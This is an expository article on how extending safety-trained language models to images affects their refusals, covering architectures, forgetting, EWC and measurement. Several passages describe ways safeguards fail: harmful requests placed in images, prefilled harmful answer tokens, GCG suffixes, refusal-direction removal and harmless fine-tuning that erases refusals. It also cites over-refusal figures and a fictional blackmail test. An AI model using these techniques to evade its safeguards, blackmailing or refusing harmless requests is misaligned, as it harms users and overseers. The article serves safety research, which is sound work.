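# How Extending a Language Model's Architecture Affects Its Learned Safety Behavior

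## What it means to extend a model and keep its safety behavior

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by using the vectors of earlier tokens, which is called attention, and partly by transforming each vector on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine all these computations.

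A model trained only on web text may respond to a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as to a request for a recipe. Developers therefore train it further, using example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests and rewards for answers that human raters or other models prefer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training traditionally taught ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright. The paper describes a shift at OpenAI toward training based on whether the answer itself is safe, which allows harmless partial answers.

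Developers use similar methods to train broader values into models. For its Claude models, Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and conduct it intends them to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training first on machine-written documents about the constitution, then on model answers to difficult questions, and then with reinforcement learning in varied settings. In one of the paper's experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%.

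A language model's refusals and values depend on the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, not on a separate module that later work could leave alone. Further training on something new can therefore erase them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This risk arises whenever developers extend a safety-trained language model (the backbone) to accept images, speech or video. They nearly always begin with an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture or a recording into vectors, but they differ in how they join it to the backbone and in what they train afterwards.

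| Route | What developers add | Which old weights change | Where the new input enters | Does a text-only prompt still follow the old computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector, backbone frozen | An encoder, and a small network that turns its output into vectors the backbone reads like word embeddings | None | At the first layer, in line with the word vectors | Yes |
| Cross-attention insertion, backbone frozen | An encoder, and new layers inside the backbone through which text positions read image features | None | At the inserted layers | Yes, if the new layers contribute nothing when there is no image |
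| Low-rank adapters | Thin trained matrices beside the old weight matrices, usually on top of a connector or cross-attention layers | The stored weights stay, but each adapted matrix acts as if it had changed | Wherever the connector or cross-attention layers put it | Only with the adapters switched off |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing of its own; it accompanies a connector or cross-attention layers | Potentially all | Wherever the connector or cross-attention layers put it | No |
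| Early fusion | Nothing; one network learns text and other inputs together from the start | There is no earlier backbone | At the first layer, in one sequence with the text | There is no old computation |

### Where the input enters, and which weights change

The table mixes two decisions that people often confuse: where the new input enters the model and which weights developers train. Building a "connector model" usually changes more than the connector. *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures* (Wadekar, Chaurasia et al., 2024) gives the general recipe. Developers first train the connector alone, with the language model and the encoder frozen, and then train the connector and the language model together. The second step leaves the architecture unchanged, but the language model may no longer answer typed prompts as it did before. Full fine-tuning is also a decision about training,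 and developers can use it with either cross-attention layers or a connector.

In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) varied the two decisions independently. With the pretrained language and vision networks frozen, a model with cross-attention layers averaged 66.7 points on four image tasks, and a model with a connector averaged 60.3. When low-rank adapters allowed the pretrained networks to change, the connector model rose to 69.5 and the cross-attention model only to 67.3. A developer who has settled on a connector thus has a strong reason, unrelated to safety, to unfreeze the language model. The effect of unfreezing on text performance is unknown in this case because the comparison left out text-only benchmarks, as *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) points out.

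Developers also have a reason to unfreeze the language model in cross-attention designs, though it seems weaker. *NVLM* (2024), which describes a family of models from Nvidia, compares frozen and unfrozen versions of one such design. Freezing prevented any loss on text but moderately reduced performance on image tasks.

The word "adapter" makes this harder to follow because it has several meanings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, uses "image adapter" for inserted cross-attention layers and "speech adapter" for a connector, and the language model stays frozen under both. "Adapter" is also a common name for a low-rank update, which alters how the language model's own matrices act. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced those updates, reserves "adapters" for a competing method that slows the finished model down. A reader who learns only that a developer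 "trained an adapter" therefore cannot tell whether the backbone changed. Connectors and low-rank adapters need separate names. A connector translates the encoder's output and changes none of the existing weights, while a low-rank adapter is a trained correction to an existing weight matrix and acts on typed text as well as on images unless someone switches it off.

The term "early fusion" is similarly ambiguous. Wadekar and colleagues apply it to every design that combines the inputs at the model's input stage, including designs that use connectors. In the table, it covers only a single network that has learned from all its inputs together, from its first layer onward.

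### Retention and transfer

Suppose someone types a request for instructions to build a weapon, and the backbone refuses. Developers then extend the backbone to accept images, and the same person types the same request. If the extended model still refuses, it has kept its safety behavior on text, which is retention. The person then attaches a picture of the request's words and types only a bland request to list the steps of the activity shown. If the model refuses again, its safety behavior also covers the new input, which is transfer.

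The last column of the table concerns only retention. A frozen backbone with a connector processes typed prompts exactly as it did before, so the design guarantees complete retention. This does not guarantee that the model will refuse a harmful request contained in an image.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, ran much the same comparison on ten vision-language models, using 472 harmful intents. Putting the request in the image instead of the text lowered the refusal rate in eight of the ten. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's rate fell the most, from 79.2% to 61.7%. Qwen3-VL-32B's hardly changed (97.8% to 97.6%), and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 94.5% to 99.5%. Transfer evidently varies a good deal between models. Measuring how much text safety any of these models had lost would require its backbone's refusal rate on the same prompts, but Li and colleagues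 tested only the finished vision-language models.

Tests of whether refusal transfers to images can be confounded in several ways. If the harmful words also appear in the typed prompt, the model may be refusing because of the text, which is why the typed query is kept bland. The mere presence of an image can also change the refusal rate. In the same experiments, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests typed without an image and 95.6% of those typed beside a blank one. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an image shifted refusal of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points in some models but had no such effect in others. A comparison without a blank-image control may therefore attribute to a picture's content an effect that any image would have had. Results also depend on whether the model can read the words in the picture. A model that can't will neither refuse nor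 help, so it will look safe if the experimenter counts harmful answers and unsafe if the experimenter counts refusals.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety behavior is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully or fails to refuse. A lower ASR is safer. The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests, usually ones that resemble harmful ones.

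A hypothetical example shows why neither attack success rate (ASR) nor over-refusal rate is enough alone. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Model A refuses all 200, so its ASR is 0% and its over-refusal rate is 100%. Model B refuses 94 of the harmful requests and 4 of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 6% and its over-refusal rate is 4%. Judged only by ASR, Model A is safer, even though it is useless. A model that answers every request would have a lower over-refusal rate than either.

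*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model close to model A, made by extending Meta's Llama 2 Chat to images and then fine-tuning it on safety examples. The fine-tuning lowered the ASR on typed requests from 54.4% to 0.7%. It also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording (how to kill a Python process, for instance), from 19.6% to 73.2%. The original backbone had an ASR of 10.4% and refused 68.0% of the XSTest questions. The extension had therefore made the model less safe and less likely to refuse harmless questions, and the safety training reversed both changes. Either measure alone would be misleading, as would both without the backbone's results for comparison.

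Models can also over-refuse when given images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) uses the same prompt throughout, asking the model to describe a picture that contains a written instruction. The instruction may ask how to make a bomb or how to make a cake, so a model can't do well by refusing every picture with writing in it.

### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Researchers rarely read all of the hundreds or thousands of answers in a test set. The simplest alternative is keyword matching, in which a script counts any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal. Other researchers use a classifier, which is a model trained to label answers, or give a general language model written instructions for judging them.

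Keyword matching misses refusals that don't use the expected phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares it with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models and finds that they agree on 77.5%. When keyword matching flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly indirect ones. A judge model fine-tuned for the task agreed with the human labels about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. Keyword matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), with 90.0% agreement on answers to XSTest, compared with 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier. The method's error rate seems to depend on the models and the prompts.

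A keyword script that mistakes a polite, indirect refusal for compliance overstates attack success rate (ASR) wherever ASR means "did not refuse", and it understates over-refusal. Lee and colleagues measured ASR with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, but measured over-refusal with keywords, so their 73.2% over-refusal rate is more likely too low than too high. Newer safety training will probably make keyword scripts less accurate. A model that follows the approach of Yuan and colleagues may give a safe, general answer to a risky biology question, and a keyword script will count that harmless answer as a failure to refuse.

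Classifiers and judge models also disagree, partly because they define harm differently. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight scoring methods to the same answers from two Llama models. Under GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimized string to the request, the models' ASRs were nearly equal by one person's labels, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. They were 4.4% and 1.9% by one classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% by another, so a researcher could have declared either model safer by choosing the classifier. Under a much stronger attack, which edits the model's internal activations to suppress refusal, ASR was more than 50 points higher than under GCG by all eight methods. In studies of extended models, large changes in ASR are therefore more trustworthy than differences of a few points, especially when comparing papers that scored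 their answers differently.

### Refusal is only part of safety behavior

Safety behavior also includes the values a model shows when it does answer, but there is little evidence about these because most studies measure refusal. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking text models and found that 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR) and only 3 measured whether the model remained useful. Research on models extended to images follows much the same pattern, and few studies test whether a model's moral judgments stay the same when the type of input changes.

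*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is one of the exceptions. It presents moral dilemmas as text, as captions and as images. In one part of the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 1.06% of the dilemmas in text form and 0.51% in image form. The second rate is about half the first, but the model answered about 99% of the dilemmas in both forms, and the refusal rate does not measure which choices it made in those answers.

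## Why new training erases safety behavior

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how poorly a model's outputs fit the training examples. Safety training lowers it by making refusals of harmful requests more probable, while training that extends the model to images lowers it by making correct captions and answers about pictures more probable. Each step of the image training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the image loss fastest. That loss includes no safety examples, so it doesn't rise when a step damages the model's refusals.

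Continual learning is the study of models that learn one task after another. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) apply this framing to language models, treating safety as the first task and a later adaptation as the second. A network with billions of weights probably has many settings that would handle both tasks well, so forgetting doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the capacity for both. But training on the second task alone does not favor those settings over ones that handle only the new task.

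Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old behavior) and plasticity (being able to learn something new). Freezing all of a model's weights keeps its old behavior intact but prevents it from learning. Letting all the weights change gives the model the most room to learn the new task, but nothing protects the old one.

### What a weight change costs

Let θ* stand for the weights at the end of safety training and d for the change that the new training makes to them. For small changes, a Taylor expansion approximates the new safety loss:

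L(θ* + d) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the slope of the safety loss at θ*, and H is its curvature, a matrix describing how fast the slope changes in each direction. *PLATE* (2026), which uses the same expansion to design adapters that forget less, points out that the slope is close to zero in a well-trained model. The middle term is then negligible, and the safety loss rises by about ½ dᵀHd.

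How much a change to a model's weights raises the safety loss can depend more on the direction of the change than on its length or the number of weights that move. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. A step of (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by ½(100 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1²) = 0.505. A step of (0.01, 0.5) is about three and a half times as long but raises the loss by only ½(100 × 0.01² + 1 × 0.5²) = 0.13. Changing the first weight alone by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, nearly four times as much as the longer step that changes both.

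*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) applies this approximation to two tasks in sequence and concludes that a model forgets less if its first training ended in a flatter minimum. The largest curvature also gives an upper limit on forgetting, but the limit can be very loose. For the longer step above, the limit is 12.5, almost a hundred times the actual forgetting.

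Harmless fine-tuning often damages safety, although random changes to the weights should do little damage if only a few directions are steep. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the expected damage from a random step depends on the average curvature over all the weights, which is tiny in a model with billions of weights and a handful of steep directions. So either the fine-tuning steps are not random with respect to safety, or the curvature changes during training.

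### Elastic weight consolidation

One possible remedy is to add the approximation's estimate of the increase in safety loss to the new loss, so that training minimizes both together. The obstacle is the size of H, which has about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes two simplifications. It replaces the curvature with the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives. To calculate it for weight i, one takes the derivative of the log-probability of the model's answer with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over prompts and answers:

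Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(answer | prompt) / ∂θᵢ)²

This substitution works because the second derivative of −log p equals (∂ log p)² minus ∂²p / p. Averaged over the model's own answers, the last term is zero, since the probabilities always sum to one. If the model's answers also match the safety data, the Fisher information equals the average curvature of the safety loss. The other simplification is to keep only one number per weight and ignore interactions between weights. Training then minimizes

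L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where λ sets the balance between stability and plasticity. At zero, nothing protects safety, and at very high values the important weights hardly move.

If the new loss in the two-weight model falls by 1 for each unit that either weight moves, and λ is 1, the best step is (0.01, 1), because each weight moves in inverse proportion to its importance. This step lowers the new loss by 1.01 and raises the safety loss by 0.505. The step of (0.1, 0.1) raises the safety loss by the same amount but lowers the new loss by only 0.2.

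### Where the approximation fails

Because EWC ignores interactions between weights, it can miss the directions in which the loss rises steeply. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 when two weights move together and 1 when they move in opposite directions. Each weight individually has a curvature of 50.5, so EWC estimates that weight changes of (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) would each increase the loss by 0.505. The true increases are 1.0 and 0.01, respectively.

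The slope of the safety loss may also not be zero at the starting weights. To derive the Fisher form, Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is already optimal for every safety skill, which they acknowledge is an idealization. Developers train for both helpfulness and safety, and the final weights are presumably a compromise between the two. If the slope is not zero, a small step can raise the safety loss directly, whatever the curvature.

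A third difficulty is that the curvature at θ* describes only the immediate neighborhood of θ*. Springer and colleagues consider training that begins entirely along flat directions. As the weights move, the direction of steepest descent for the new task changes and can turn toward directions that are steep for safety. Early in training, the drift along these steep directions grows with the square of training time t. The damage to safety grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A defense that identifies the sensitive directions only once, before training, would miss this drift.

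The t⁴ result is a lower bound that holds only if the new task bends the path in this way. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending in real models because the calculation takes too much computation. They instead tested a simpler score, the overlap between the weight change and the steep safety directions, on two small models and seven datasets. The score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety badly from the milder ones under full fine-tuning, but it showed no clear relation to harmfulness with low-rank adapters.

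### Comparing outputs instead of weights

For small steps, ½ dᵀFd also approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over possible answers of p_old × log(p_old / p_new). It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the new model gives low probability to answers that were likely under the old model. EWC therefore indirectly limits how much the outputs on old prompts change.

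Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured the divergence on the new task's prompts, which requires no data from the old task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with fixed example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding the model's own answers when they were correct (reinforcement learning). At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less on general benchmarks. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes some of the model's existing answers more probable, so it tends to find a solution close to the old model, while fixed examples can move the model arbitrarily far from it.

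"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" tested the cause of forgetting in a small network that classified digits and pictures of clothing. The network was retrained on digits alone, then tested on clothing to measure what it had forgotten. A curve based on the KL divergence between the original and retrained networks' outputs on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for a curve based on Fisher-weighted weight change, which elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to minimize the divergence, so the divergence seems to matter more than the training method.

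The relation between divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models, where the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models and datasets, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues measured general abilities, not refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues provide some evidence on safety. They gave five models safety training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with many different settings. Safety scores fell as the divergence from the starting model grew, though they fell less in larger models.

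For a new kind of input, such as images, this comparison has no useful baseline until developers have trained a connector or cross-attention layers, because a backbone that has never received images can't answer questions about them meaningfully. After that, developers could measure how much the answers change with further training.

### What the remedies hold fixed

The most cautious remedies freeze the old weights and put everything new in separate modules. Progressive networks, which DeepMind researchers proposed in 2016, freeze the network that learned the first task and add a second one beside it. The new network's layers take the frozen layers' outputs as input but can't change the frozen weights. Connectors and inserted cross-attention layers follow the same principle when the backbone stays frozen. This preserves the old computation, but the model grows with each task, and the new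 modules have to work with the frozen layers' outputs as they are.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) holds only the important weights nearly fixed, so it depends on a good estimate of which weights matter. Projection methods are similar, but they remove the part of each update that lies along directions thought to matter for safety.

Another approach penalizes the model during the new training when its output probabilities on chosen prompts differ from the old model's. The weights can still change a lot, as long as those outputs stay close to the old ones. How well this protects safety behavior depends on how well the prompts represent the situations that matter.

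Rehearsal mixes old safety examples into the new training data, so the safety loss influences every update that includes them. It doesn't require estimating curvature. Its weakness is again limited coverage, since a model may keep refusing the kinds of requests it rehearses but stop refusing others.

All of these methods act during or after the new training, so they give no protection if a later developer leaves them out. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the safety training. Their method rewards the model for remaining safe across all the nearby models, as measured by KL divergence, that later training might produce. In terms of the approximation, it aims to make the starting point flatter rather than to improve the step.

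### Is safety more fragile than other abilities?

Nothing so far explains why refusals would disappear sooner than grammar or arithmetic. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss of safety with the loss of general knowledge in models fully fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged much more than safety. Qwen 2.5 7B gives clearer evidence that safety is especially fragile. Its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

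There are three main explanations, and more than one may be true. Refusal may depend too heavily on the first few words of an answer, it may depend on a small part of the network, or ordinary training examples may directly counteract it.

### Refusal and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, and calls this shallow alignment. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Evidently a model can continue a refusal without safety training, so the training can succeed by teaching it to start one.

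When Qi and colleagues began the safety-trained model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose to 42.1%. With 20 tokens, it reached 56.1%.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary training produces this pattern. The learning signal at each token shrinks as the model becomes more confident of that token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1%, the signal on that token's score is 0.99, but at 95% it is only 0.05. Before safety training, the opening words of a refusal are unlikely, but the later words are likely once the refusal has begun, so most of the learning happens at the start. The proof assumes the model is nearly certain of later tokens. In the Llama models they measured, the probabilities settled at around one half, so the later signal would shrink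 without vanishing.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that training on text in sequence concentrates learning on early tokens, whichever alignment method developers use. The degree of shallowness can still change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with a standard preference-training method. Averaged over three models, the staged schedule raised suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

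Qi and colleagues tested whether refusals are easy to erase because safety training is shallow, meaning that it changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. They fine-tuned models on harmless tasks with and without a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens. Training Llama 2 7B Chat to summarize conversations raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, ASR rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This is strong evidence that changes to the opening tokens contributed to the loss of refusals in that model. However, Gemma 1.1 7B's ASR rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% without the penalty, although its safety training was also shallow. Shallow safety training seems to make a model vulnerable without determining whether a particular dataset will weaken its refusals.

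A model whose refusals are shallow may still recognize harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn at later points in an answer and reads the model's internal activations there. In these activations, harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart as the answer continues. The model may therefore have the information it needs to stop but not use it.

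### Few weights, few layers or one direction

A behavior that depends on a small part of the network could be easy to break by accident. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Guo and colleagues found a similar concentration in the curvature. Of the 64 steepest directions they calculated in each part of the network, the steepest accounted for 49% of their total curvature for safety, compared with 27% for science questions.

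Other researchers study activations, the vectors that pass through the model's layers, instead of the weights. The refusal direction at a given layer is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, measured at the same token position. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) describes work by Arditi and colleagues on this direction in 13 open models. Removing it from the activations nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse. Later studies describe several directions, or a cone of them, so a single vector may be a simplification. The evidence on rehearsal addresses the separate question of whether preserving the direction keeps a model safe.

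Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that a separate part of the model handles safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Compared with removing random directions, removing these reduced mathematical ability more and harmfulness by about the same amount. Updates from harmful and useful training also overlapped more with each other than harmful updates did with the changes made by safety training.

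These results don't contradict the finding that safety has a few steep directions, because the same direction can matter a great deal for both safety and mathematics. But they suggest that blocking such directions would protect safety partly by preventing the model from learning, which is an example of the stability–plasticity trade-off. The results also don't rule out a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts share most of their dominant activation patterns, but the two groups can still differ consistently along one less dominant direction.

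It also remains uncertain which layers are fragile. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite work that places safety in a band of middle layers, while Guo and colleagues point to the last layers. After training on the 100 harmless examples, the safety curvature in one matrix of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This rise may be partly a result of the lost refusals, because Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from the slopes of the refusals' log-probabilities, which tend to steepen as refusals become less likely. They also copied the safe model's last-layer activations into the damaged model and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But a model computes its next token from that layer's output, so copying it would transfer almost any difference between the two models.

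The measurements are also hard to explain with the curvature account. Safety training had made the safety loss roughly a hundred times flatter in most layers, which should have protected the model's refusals, yet they still collapsed. A confident model has small slopes, so a low Fisher value may show only that the model refuses confidently, not that its refusals would survive a larger step.

### Training examples that reward compliance

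In ordinary datasets, including those made of captions and answers about pictures, nearly every example shows an assistant doing what the user asked. Training on these examples may therefore make the model more likely to comply in general, including with requests it used to refuse.

Guo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities and compared words that begin refusals with words that begin compliant answers. In the safe model, the refusal words became more probable than the compliant ones in the late layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the probability of the refusal words still rose, but the probability of the compliant words rose earlier and higher.

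They also selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of openly harmful data. Training on these still raised ASR to between 52% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Resemblance to harmful data increased the damage but wasn't necessary for it, as one would expect if the habit of complying causes some of the harm. But compliance alone can't explain the size of the effect. Qi and colleagues' datasets all consisted of compliant answers, yet in Llama 2 7B Chat, ASR reached 23.4% after training on summaries and only 3.3% after training on mathematics. A more decisive experiment would keep the tasks and the amount of training the same and vary only how often the examples comply.

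If new training overrides refusal without erasing it, restoring it should be easy. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting the answer with an apology also reduced ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model. This is weak evidence that the original safety training survived, because Qi and colleagues got much the same effect in models that had never had safety training. The ten-example result is more persuasive, but nobody gave the same ten examples to a model without safety training to see how quickly it would learn to refuse.

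## Connectors that leave the language model frozen

Training on images can't erase a language model's refusals if developers freeze it and the image encoder and train only the connector between them. The model's behavior is less certain when the prompt includes an image, because the language model then receives vectors unlike any in its safety training.

### From an image to an answer

An encoder divides an image into small patches and turns them into vectors. A connector then converts each vector into one the language model can use, because the model's word vectors usually have a different length and encode different things. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's CLIP encoder to turn each picture into 256 vectors. Their connector was a single linear map, and their language model was Gemma-2-2b-it,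 a small chat model from Google. The converted vectors went near the start of the prompt, before the vectors for the typed words, and the model processed the whole sequence as if it were text.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the same computation as

Z = P(E(x))

p(answer | image, question) = f([Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E is the encoder, P is the connector, and f is the frozen language model. The question's word vectors are emb(q), and the semicolon joins the two sequences end to end.

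To train the connector, developers give the model an image, a question and a correct answer, and measure the probability the model assigns to that answer. They then calculate how each of the connector's weights affects this probability. The calculation passes through the whole language model, but they update only the connector.

### Why retention is exact

A prompt without an image has no Z, and the formula reduces to f(emb(q)). This is what the backbone computed before it had a connector, so every next token keeps the same probability. In the approximation from the previous section, the weight change d is zero, so there is no need to estimate which directions are steep.

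The guarantee covers every typed prompt, including those no benchmark contains, and the values expressed in the model's answers. Freezing the model also preserves its faults, so a backbone that over-refuses or is vulnerable to a known attack will remain so.

The rest of the input has to stay the same too. Developers who add image support may also rewrite the system prompt or the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's), and either change can affect refusals. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmless requests 10 points more often when a system message simply told it to respond to the text of the request, with no image attached. "Text-only" must also mean that no image appears anywhere in the conversation, so the argument doesn't cover a typed follow-up to an earlier picture or a product that attaches a blank placeholder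 to every message.

Storing weights with fewer digits, as operators often do to save memory, also alters the computation slightly. Even identical weights can give slightly different results in different software. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues used separate programs to generate answers and to calculate updates, and accepted an average disagreement between the two of up to 0.05 in each token's log-probability, or about 5% of the probability.

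Two models with equal next-token probabilities can still give different answers, because most chat systems pick each token partly at random. Even the same model may word its refusal differently on two runs, or occasionally fail to refuse. To check that an extension has preserved safety behavior, a developer should therefore compare next-token probabilities on text-only prompts before and after the extension. These should match up to rounding.

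### Modules inside a frozen model

Developers can also place new trained parts among the frozen layers. Retention is then exact only if typed prompts bypass those parts.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter*, add ten learned vectors to each of the top 30 layers of LLaMA 7B, which has 32. In ordinary attention, a token's update is a weighted sum over the tokens in the text, Σ aⱼvⱼ. LLaMA-Adapter adds a second sum over the learned vectors:

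update = Σ aⱼvⱼ + tanh(g) Σ bₖuₖ

The weights aⱼ and bₖ are calculated separately, so the learned vectors take no attention away from the words within a layer. The gate g starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so training starts from the original computation. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was 83.9% with the zero start and 40.8% with a random one. In the image version, a small network converts the picture into one vector and adds it to each of the learned vectors.

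Once training moves g away from zero, the second sum also affects typed prompts, because the learned vectors are there with or without an image. The model then no longer retains its original behavior exactly unless the operator removes the module. Zhang and colleagues originally designed the module to turn LLaMA from a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. It averaged 52.2 on four text benchmarks, compared with 49.2 for full fine-tuning and 50.7 for low-rank adapters. The comparison leaves out the original LLaMA, so it doesn't show how much each method preserves. It also couldn't show much about refusals, because that LLaMA had no safety training.

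Block expansion, a related method, inserts whole new layers that have no effect at first. It has the same limitation, because once the new layers are trained, they also process typed prompts unless something routes those prompts around them.

The Inner-Adaptor Architecture (*IAA*; Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) inserts 8 or 14 trained layers into a frozen Llama 3 8B, each starting as a copy of the frozen layer before it. It also adds a second table of word vectors and a second output layer, both trained. A prompt with an image goes through all the new parts, while a text-only prompt uses only the original model.

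They compared the 8-layer version with a model that used the same 1.2 million training examples but had an ordinary connector and an unfrozen Llama 3 8B. The frozen design scored 68.4 on MMLU, and the unfrozen one 55.8. On HumanEval, a programming test, the scores were 59.2 and 38.4. The frozen design was also slightly better on images, scoring 1,560 against 1,506 on the perception part of MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures. However, it needed more computation because its eight extra layers equal a quarter of the backbone's depth, and average response time rose from 0.103 to 0.124 seconds.

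Wang and colleagues did not test refusal. Because of the routing, the model retains its refusal behavior on text-only prompts, provided that the software always sends them down the original path. That behavior is less certain to transfer to prompts with images than it is with a plain connector, because even the typed words then pass through new word vectors and new layers. The model answering those prompts is in effect partly retrained.

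### How a connector changes behavior

Training rewards a connector for any vectors that make the target answers likely, even if they don't describe the picture or also carry other information. Typed text can supply only vectors from the model's fixed vocabulary, whereas a connector can output any vector. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues compared the connector's output with every word vector in GLM-5.2, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest match averaged 0.059, hardly more than the 0.057 for random vectors.

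Their experiments include a clear case of a connector changing a frozen model's behavior. They joined the encoder from Kimi K2.6, a model that accepts images, to several text-only models through connectors of about 50 million parameters. The largest of these text-only models, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion parameters. They first trained the connectors on 131,072 conversations about images. The text-only models can write their reasoning in a marked block before they answer, but that block was always empty in the training conversations.

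The connectors learned to elicit immediate answers, and they still did so when the researchers explicitly switched reasoning on. Qwen3 4B reasoned in only 19% of its responses to MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, and in none of its responses to six single-image tasks from BLINK, a test of visual perception. Larger models reasoned more often. Qwen3 14B did so in 81% of MMMU-Pro responses and 58% of BLINK responses, and Qwen3 32B in 62% and 80%. None of these models' own weights had changed, so with reasoning switched on they would have handled a typed prompt exactly as before.

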